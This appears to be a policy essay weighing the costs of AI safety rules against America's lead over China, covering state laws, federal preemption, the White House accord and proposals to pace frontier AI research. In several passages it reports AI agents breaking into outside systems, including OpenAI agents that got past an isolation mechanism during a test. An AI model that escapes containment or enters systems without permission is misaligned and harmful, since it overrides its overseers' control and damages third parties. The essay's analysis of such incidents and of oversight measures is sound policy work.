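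Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's premises but rejects his calculation. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that the calculation works only if a company can keep safety work separate from everything else, which no organisation can. Engineers have to wait for approvals, and they try fewer ideas. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in its legal department, and he thinks they slow the company down by far more than that. He also expects rules to grow, because regulators rarely give up powers and the bureaucracy that enforces a sensible rule goes on to write others.

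Krishnan is right that money is the wrong unit for measuring the burden of safety rules. Alexander's own informants told him that delay was a large part of that burden, but he converted it into a percentage of training costs, even though a company can't buy back lost time. Krishnan's comparison with Facebook is less convincing, because Facebook's lawyers deal with privacy, advertising, mergers and lawsuits all over the world, and he doesn't measure how much they slow the company down. He also mentions that the lawyers may prevent enough harm to justify slowing it down.

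Krishnan and Alexander both cite aviation rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Krishnan uses them to show how regulation expands, while Alexander uses them to show that governments overreact to disasters, which is a reason to accept small rules that make a disaster less likely. The example fits Alexander's point better, since the new security rules followed an attack and didn't grow out of mild earlier ones. The two writers disagree less than their titles suggest. Krishnan says most of the rules under discussion don't yet seem to do serious harm, and he thinks restrictions on chip sales are probably good.

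Costs under actual laws would be better evidence than either man's guesses. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, which most had already written, and to report serious incidents. If compliance took 20 people at $1 million each, it would cost less than a thousandth of Alexander's figure for GPT-6. The law hasn't prevented frequent releases either. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September, and Fable 5.2 by December. But the law might have delayed each release by a week or two without anyone outside the company noticing.

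Early estimates of the cost of the European Union's AI Act show how easily such figures can be wrong. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated compliance costs of up to 17 percent. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used that figure to predict that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The study's researchers objected that 17 percent was the most a company would pay if it had no existing quality controls, and that it applied only to high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants. These estimates don't cover the rules for frontier models, which legislators added later.

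American companies may lose some of their lead because they don't know what the rules will be. scaling01 suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because the law on releasing them was unclear, and guessed that more thorough safety testing by American companies might hide another month of their lead. Both are guesses, but they suggest that caution already delays American releases by some weeks, much of it without any law requiring it.

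### Delay, overhead and chip sales in days

Suppose ten times the computing power is worth *D* days of lead. Alexander's rule of thumb puts *D* between 365 and 730. If every further factor of ten is worth the same, a policy that cuts the advantage from *r*₁ to *r*₂ costs

*D* × log₁₀(*r*₁ ÷ *r*₂) days.

A rule that makes training 1 percent more expensive cuts the advantage from 10 to 9.9, which costs two or three days.

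Suppose America starts the year with 100 units of computing power and China with 10, and that both would double their stock without chip sales to China. If sales let China add 50 units instead of 10, which matches IFP's projection that America would add only twice as much as China, the year ends at 200 to 60. America then has 3.3 times China's computing power instead of 10 times, which shortens its lead by between 174 and 348 days. If sales let China add 20 units, the lead shrinks by between 64 and 129 days.

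| Change | Days of lead lost |
|---|---|
| Training costs 1 percent more | 2 to 3 |
| Training costs 2 percent more | 3 to 6 |
| Training costs 10 percent more | 15 to 30 |
| Releases wait 30 days for tests, while work on the next model continues | 30, once |
| Work on the next model waits as well, three times a year | 90 a year |
| Paperwork slows all development by 5 percent | 18 a year |
| Chip sales double what China adds in a year | 64 to 129 |
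| Chip sales multiply what China adds in a year by five | 174 to 348 |

The money spent on following safety rules hardly affects the lead. Even if Alexander's 2 percent estimate is five times too low, the true figure is 10 percent, which would set America back a month at most. Delaying releases matters much more, and how much depends on what the engineers do in the meantime. If they carry on with the next model, every release comes out 30 days later than it would have, but the delays don't accumulate. If they have to stop and wait, America loses 90 days a year, about as much as its whole lead on Raschka's index. A government that wants tests without losing the race should therefore let companies run them alongside other work, and should give its own inspectors a deadline.

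If Krishnan's friction slows development by 5 percent, it shortens the lead by 18 days a year. That is several times Alexander's estimate but well below the loss from even the smaller increase in chip sales. The friction would have to slow development by nearly a fifth to match that loss.

Alexander's rule of thumb may well exaggerate how much lead chips provide, given that the measured gap between models is only three to eight months. If ten times the computing power is worth eight months, the smaller increase in chip sales would shorten the lead by about 42 days, not much more than a single month's delay would. Selling chips on the larger scale would still shorten the lead about 55 times as much as a 2 percent rise in training costs, because the same conversion from computing power to time applies to both.

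### Heavier rules

Alexander accepts that stronger safety rules could slow American AI substantially. He thinks the Chinese threat would then be a fair objection to them, especially once China can make enough chips of its own.

Licensing is the milder case. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in ten months. A licence that took as long would erase America's lead by every estimate of the gap between models, if the lead is measured by what its public and businesses can use. The loss would be much smaller if the company could use the model for its own research while it waited, but much of the danger would remain, since a model can escape or help build its successor without ever going on sale. Requiring a licence before training begins would address that danger better but sacrifice more of the lead. If companies had to wait six months before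 training each new generation, China would probably take the lead within a year or two.

Limits on the speed of AI development or the size of training runs would set America back even more. By the same formula as before, a rule that halved the computing power in America's largest training runs would set it back by 110 to 220 days. If America developed AI at half speed and China didn't slow down at all, a three-month lead would last six months and an eight-month lead would last 16 months. China would slow down somewhat, because it would have fewer new American ideas and outputs to copy, but nobody knows by how much.

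Rules for the people who use AI pose a different risk to America's lead. Alexander cites a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to check each year whether the AI systems they use to make decisions discriminate. Such a law could discourage thousands of small organisations from using AI at all, even though it takes no computing power away from OpenAI, and adoption is where China has the best chance of winning. Krishnan agrees with him about this danger. Race-first advocates would do better to worry about laws like this, and about chip sales, than about a requirement to test a few of the largest models.

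## What race-first policy has done to regulation and safety

American officials have cited the race with China to oppose some of the least demanding safety rules available. An order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share their safety test results. They didn't need permission to train or release anything. Hardly any model was that large when Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, so the reporting duty can't have slowed companies much. The White House called the old requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, as the law professor Gilad Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). A week after the repeal, with investors alarmed by DeepSeek's R1 model, David Sacks wrote that Biden's order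 had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 applied the argument more widely. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the plan aimed to innovate faster than America's competitors and "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Agencies were to consider a state's AI rules before giving it AI-related money. But the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also promised research into how models work and how to control them, and government tests of frontier models for national security risks. Officials evidently saw no conflict between winning the race and doing at least this much safety work.

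The administration also added requirements when it had goals other than winning the race. That same month Trump signed an order against federal use of AI models with ideological biases, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Companies that want federal contracts have to comply, even if doing so slows them down.

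The armed forces took race-first policy furthest. In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment" and said he wanted new models in military use within 30 days of their public release. A month may be enough to learn whether a model summarises reports well, but it is very little time to find rare failures in a system that helps choose targets. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Officials argued that a contractor shouldn't decide how the military uses a lawful tool, an argument that doesn't depend on competition with China.

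### The campaign against state laws

Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so the states have written their own. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to the budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz said that month that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, after Republican governors objected that it would weaken child safety and states' rights, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Nearly all of those senators wanted to beat China, but they didn't think that required barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans tried to revive the ban that autumn, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), and failed again.

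Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override the states.

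Colorado is the clearest case of a state retreating. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the state's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, which mostly requires companies to tell people when an AI system helped make an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. EPIC complained that the new law drops many safety and testing requirements. But businesses had attacked the old law since 2024, and the state had already delayed it, so Colorado might have replaced it without federal pressure. The Justice Department's case also had little to do with China. The department argued that preventing unequal outcomes would force companies to take race and sex into account, in breach of the Constitution.

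Congress has moved some way towards a deal. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also let a cabinet secretary restrict a frontier model that threatens an imminent catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This is a much heavier measure than the reporting duty Trump repealed, though the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

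In November Trahan proposed changing the bill so that state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats won the midterm elections and will control both chambers from January (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), though Trump can still veto what they pass. As of December 2026, after 19 months of attempts, the federal government has not overridden any state's frontier AI law.

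### What the states kept

The laws that survived mostly require companies to disclose information. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, which instead imposes much lighter reporting duties and protects employees who raise concerns.

New York also softened its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it about a week after Trump's order against state laws, but only once legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

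Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

A race-first advocate could say the argument worked as it should, since states dropped the rules most likely to slow companies down and kept ones that cost companies little. But companies had ordinary commercial reasons to fight the stricter bills, and they have long cited China to support their case. Abiri reports that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how, by June 2026, OpenAI was proposing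 to write several of those laws into federal law. China was no weaker by then, but OpenAI faced several state laws and had more to gain from a single standard.

### How Mythos changed the White House's mind

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that hackers could do serious damage with it. The announcement set off a scramble inside an administration that had put innovation ahead of almost everything else, according to a news story in the Jewish World Review. Officials drafted an order inviting companies to let the government examine their best models for national security risks. Trump cancelled the signing planned for 21 May because he didn't want to do anything that might "get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed a revised order in June without a ceremony, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that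 invites vetting of top AI models*.

The review is voluntary. In August the White House and the leading companies agreed on a framework for it, but the government kept the text private, which annoyed smaller AI companies (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

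This episode is good evidence that a race-first government will accept some precaution when it sees a direct threat to national security. It also shows that the race argument can hold up a safety measure officials already want. Trump delayed the order and sent it back for changes because he feared losing the US lead in AI.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of 29 September 2026 came after a run of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Meta and xAI (Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk), Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the document's own title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company that trains and deploys frontier models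 should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
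4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The signers wrote only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

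According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the six companies already had several of these practices in place. The practices don't always work. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. The third and fourth layers could still help, because they give a say to people whose job isn't to ship the product. But none of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditors find, or to hold back a model that worries the auditors.

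| Measure | Starts | Main duties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety plan, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits | Binding state law |
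| White House Accord | September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |

### Abiri's case that the gains don't arrive

Abiri calls the belief behind race-first policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters think a month of extra speed does more for national security than any safety rule could, so a country should win first and regulate later. He argues that this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules cause serious delay, and winning adds more security than rushing takes away. He thinks all three assumptions are false. If every country acts on them, he expects "mutually assured deregulation", in which each country's rush makes all of them more vulnerable.

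Abiri's evidence on America's lead comes mainly from a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although America had far more computing power and private investment. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open publication and researchers who change jobs. These comparisons make the two countries look closer than they were, since models that please users equally can differ a great deal at hacking or difficult programming. But later and better measurements also put the lead at months, so he is right that America hasn't gained a lasting lead.

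But rapid copying also weakens Abiri's own conclusion that policymakers are trading permanent safety for temporary speed. No American rule could have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. If dangerous abilities reach everyone within months, the safety one country gains by regulating its own companies may be temporary too. Abiri could answer that followers learn from the leader, so a slower America would slow everyone. That is probably true to some extent, but nobody has measured how much.

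He also concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, as Aschenbrenner expects it to. Evidence that past leads were short doesn't refute that forecast.

Abiri's evidence on delay comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets firms try out new products under supervision, which cut the time they needed for approval by 40 percent. In America, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. These are good examples of how to run a regulator, but they compare fast regulation with slow regulation, while a race-first advocate wants to compare regulation with no regulation.

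Other examples are weaker still. Abiri's early evidence about AI rules includes a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. To show that China regulates AI too, he mentions that a security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot for about six months, which is the kind of delay that race-first advocates fear. He also admits that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The low estimated cost of testing a few large models supports his conclusion better than these examples do, but only for light rules.

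His third point, that haste would make a country's own systems a danger to its security, has gained support since he wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked an American company. Some safety rules clearly protect the country that adopts them whatever China does, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check whether an order matches a dangerous virus. But his argument is less persuasive to someone who mainly fears a stronger Chinese army, because American safety rules wouldn't weaken that army.

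There is little evidence that China is deregulating in step with the United States. Abiri points out that China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, apparently to help its companies. But it did so 18 months before Trump repealed Biden's AI order, and it has since added official guidance on loss of control over AI.

### Europe's delay

The European Union fits Abiri's pattern better. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The same week, the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for some products. The Commission proposed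 the delay partly to make European companies more competitive and partly because the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply weren't ready.

Europe worries about falling behind both China and the United States economically, and isn't trying to reach superintelligence before China. The Commission left the duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, largely unchanged. Europe's best hope is to adopt AI quickly, so delaying rules on everyday uses while keeping those for the most powerful models is defensible. But the delay may not help much. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

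### Competition inside the companies

Competition has weakened some companies' safety promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The *Financial Times* reported that month that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, down from months. On the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu.

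Anthropic's case is the best documented. In 2023 it promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, even if that meant stopping alone. It dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that governments had turned towards competitiveness and that safety had made little progress in Washington. Anthropic still promises regular public reports on the risks of its models, and says it will delay development if it believes both that it is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

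This is the race-first argument applied to companies, and it has the same weakness. A company that promises to slow down only when it is ahead must judge its own lead, and the people who make that judgement have a great deal to lose by stopping. But a company that stopped alone would probably have had little effect on the total danger, since OpenAI, Google and xAI would have carried on.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the broken promise. The signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and some people who want AI to advance faster (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). By 24 November the organisers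 had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the statement is a judgement about Anthropic's conduct rather than a measurement of its safety work, and it doesn't show that its competitors are any safer.

Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted access to Mythos, and it has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Companies seem to be testing more than they did in 2023 but committing less firmly to act on bad results.

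OpenAI and Anthropic would have strong reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry. The competitors they watch most closely are each other and Google, and they are competing largely for money. Basu reports that in a leaked share prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks. But Chinese competition does sometimes speed the companies up directly. After DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some of its own releases.

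China's larger effect is indirect. Competition between AI companies creates much of the pressure to cut corners. One American law could let them all slow down without any losing ground to the others, and several of their leaders have asked for something like this. The federal government has refused, and the main reason it gives publicly is rivalry with China.

### Safety measures that help a country win

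Even a government that cares only about winning has reasons to want some safety rules:

- **Security for model weights.** Companies underinvest in security because the country bears much of the loss from a theft, so there is a good case for making it compulsory.
- **Reliable military systems.** A commander can't use a weapon that sometimes picks the wrong target or that an enemy can trick with a hidden instruction. Testing takes time, but an army that skips it may discover the fault in battle.
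- **Incident reporting.** If a model breaks out of one company's test, the government needs to know quickly, and other companies with similar models need to look for the same fault. A report after the event delays no release.
- **Government expertise.** IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing centre, and better intelligence on foreign AI. Officials who can't measure either country's models can't know how large the lead is.
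- **A way to stop a dangerous model.** A model that disabled American power stations would help China more than a short delay would. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cost companies nothing unless someone used it.

IFP also wants Congress to make companies disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research, and to protect employees who report problems. A race-first government should find this easy to accept, because if AI systems do most of the research on the next model, a hidden fault in them could spoil the work that is supposed to win the race.

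## Slowing down without the rival's agreement

In January 2026 Dario Amodei thought slowing AI down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on developing it if democracies held back. By September he wanted to slow it down anyway. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, attributes the reversal to faster self-improvement in AI and the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei still expected China to carry on, so his plan depends on how far one country can slow down alone.

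Parrack describes pacing as running frontier research below its top speed, for example by capping the computing power companies use for it, while they continue to deploy AI. A country that slowed down this way would keep most of the economic and military benefit of the models it already had.

### How much of a lead a country can spend

A government that wants to slow down alone must first estimate its lead. It should keep part of that lead in reserve, because the estimate may be wrong and the rival may have a model that nobody outside has seen. It can use the rest for safety work, and it should decide in advance what would make it speed up again.

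As an invented example, suppose America is nine months ahead of China and both countries have been advancing at the same speed. America decides to keep three months of that lead in reserve and cuts its research to half speed. If China continues at full speed, America loses half a month of its lead every month. If China slows to three-quarters speed because it has less American work to copy, America loses only a quarter of a month.

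| | China keeps its full speed | China slows to three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Time until only the reserve is left | 12 months | 24 months |
| American progress in that time | 6 months' worth | 12 months' worth |
| Extra time for safety work | 6 months | 12 months |
| Result if the lead was really 5 months | China is 1 month ahead | China is 1 month ahead |

If China doesn't slow down at all, America gains exactly six months of extra time by giving up six months of its lead, whatever speed it chooses. It could stop AI development completely for six months or continue at half speed for twelve. Half speed is probably better because safety researchers would then get some newer models to study.

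The result depends heavily on the estimate of the lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Keeping three months in reserve would leave three to nine months for slowing down. Raschka's index put the lead at about three months in December, so the same reserve would leave no time.

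Several events should make the government speed up again, or at least reconsider:

- China's best model comes within the reserve.
- Intelligence agencies learn that China is pooling its chips for one large training project.
- Someone steals a leading American model.
- The companies finish the safety work that they slowed down to do.

The government may get little warning that the gap is closing. A single release can close months of it, as Moonshot's did in November, so a three-month reserve could disappear at once. The government would do better to average the gap over several releases. It should also make sure that companies can speed up quickly. A company that has capped its research can start using its idle chips again within days, but one that has stopped building data centres may need years.

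### Whether a slower leader slows the follower

The second column of the table assumes that China advances partly by copying. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a government should ask how large the gap would be if America slowed down. They divide China's progress into a part that comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes distillation, smuggled chips, spying, and the help Chinese engineers get from using American models.

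Let *h* be the home-grown share of China's progress, and suppose that the rest moves at America's speed. If America runs at a fraction *a* of full speed, China runs at *h* + (1 − *h*)*a*. The gap then closes by *h*(1 − *a*) each month. America gives up (1 − *a*) of a month's progress each month, so the total extra time is

extra time = lead to spend ÷ *h*.

If America gives up six months of its lead over China, it gains six months for precaution when all of China's progress is home-grown, a year when half of it is, and two years when a quarter is.

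Nobody has measured *h*. *America First*, a newsletter post written soon after Moonshot published Kimi K3, argues that slowing American models alone might slow the whole world, even without a treaty. But its author admits the evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets". Anthropic said in July that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls at the time, so it had a reason to stress copying. The best evidence may be that Chinese companies have stayed so close with about a tenth of America's computing power.

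There are also good reasons to expect a weaker effect than the formula suggests. *America First* notes that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use. And if China is nine months behind, it can keep learning from existing American models for some time after America slows down, so it might not slow until it had closed much of the gap.

Stopping China from copying American work would help more than relying on that copying to make China slow down when America does. Suppose half of China's progress comes from American work and America cuts all of that off. China then falls to half speed whatever America does, and America could run at half speed indefinitely without losing any of its lead. No government could cut off everything, but this helps explain why tilmanr and Schaeffer pay particular attention to distillation, which they think is important and fairly easy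 to fix.

*America First* also suggests that American companies could release new models more slowly while continuing to improve them in private. Followers would have less to copy, and the leader would lose nothing. But this would do little about loss of control, which can happen before a model is released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests.

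### Slowing down with more chips

Parrack thinks America could slow its research without losing any of its lead. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The gain in speed is smaller than 3.5 times because researchers can't run every experiment at once. By the same relationship, a company that used only twice its Chinese rival's computing power on research would still do research about 1.4 times as fast, and would have more than 40 percent of its chips left for safety, security and customers.

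But if American research has been that much faster, the gap between models should have grown, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that it hasn't. Chinese companies probably make up the difference by copying American work. China could also pool its chips, an objection Parrack considers. Four Chinese companies the size of the American company's counterpart would together have slightly more chips than the American company, and American companies can't easily combine theirs.

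Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might be no slower overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back weeks to months, and the company has told more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems. This is a fair point about OpenAI, but one company's setbacks don't slow a country down much if the company's domestic competitors keep going.

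### Amodei's plan

Amodei's September essay set out three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Every frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
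3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that they comply.

In practice, coordination among democracies would mostly mean coordination among a few American companies. The Toda Peace Institute had already objected to Amodei's focus on democracies, arguing that if the risks are as large as he says, governance can't be limited to one coalition, and that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks should help set the standards. This is a good argument for step three but doesn't justify delaying step two.

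Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he says that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard objects that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but treats it as an obedient tool when he discusses China. This is only half right, because Amodei mentions China's alignment risks first. But if Chinese developers lost control of their AI, China would suffer too, so it has a reason to be careful, which Amodei's limit doesn't account for.

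Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. It proposed five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
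2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could make the wait much longer.
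5. Past certain thresholds of capability, a company may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also says companies that follow the rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. To restrain China in the meantime, Amodei supports three bills on chips.

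Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. Parekh reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it to make future models more capable, though its safety and security teams can. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

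### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei is sincere but that AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He points out that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing he wants others to do, and that Anthropic can revise the proposals if they get in its way. Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

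Karpf's most specific objection is to embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the government sends them and can impose large fines. An evaluator who sits in Anthropic's offices, does similar work to its staff and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If the company's funders pay evaluators as much as its engineers earn, the evaluators are no longer independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's use of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop its client's fraud.

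The arrangements so far only partly address Karpf's criticism. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that six people from METR have employee-like access, and that the company can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI agreed in November to admit four organisations, which publish independently, although it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Evaluators can therefore tell the public about a problem, but they can't make either company fix it. Amodei's law would give the government that power, so Karpf's criticism applies much more to the voluntary arrangements than to the law.

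OpenAI's decision also gives some support to Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. But the White House accord called for outside evaluators between the earlier example and OpenAI's decision, so the example may not have been the main cause. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up everyone else.

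American competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so a joint promise by AI companies to delay better models could be illegal. Companies can usually share safety research or agree on how to test models, but agreeing to limit the pace of development is much riskier without government backing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from these laws a "ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, since a broad exemption could let the largest companies protect their profits or keep out newcomers. If Congress set the limit itself, companies could slow down by obeying the law, without making an agreement with each other.

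Many of the people who build AI have asked for government help. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of frontier AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. But *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September and said that AI companies can regulate themselves. Amodei had not asked for one.

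### A gift to China

Some people outside Trump's government share his complaint that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thinks the president's instincts are right.

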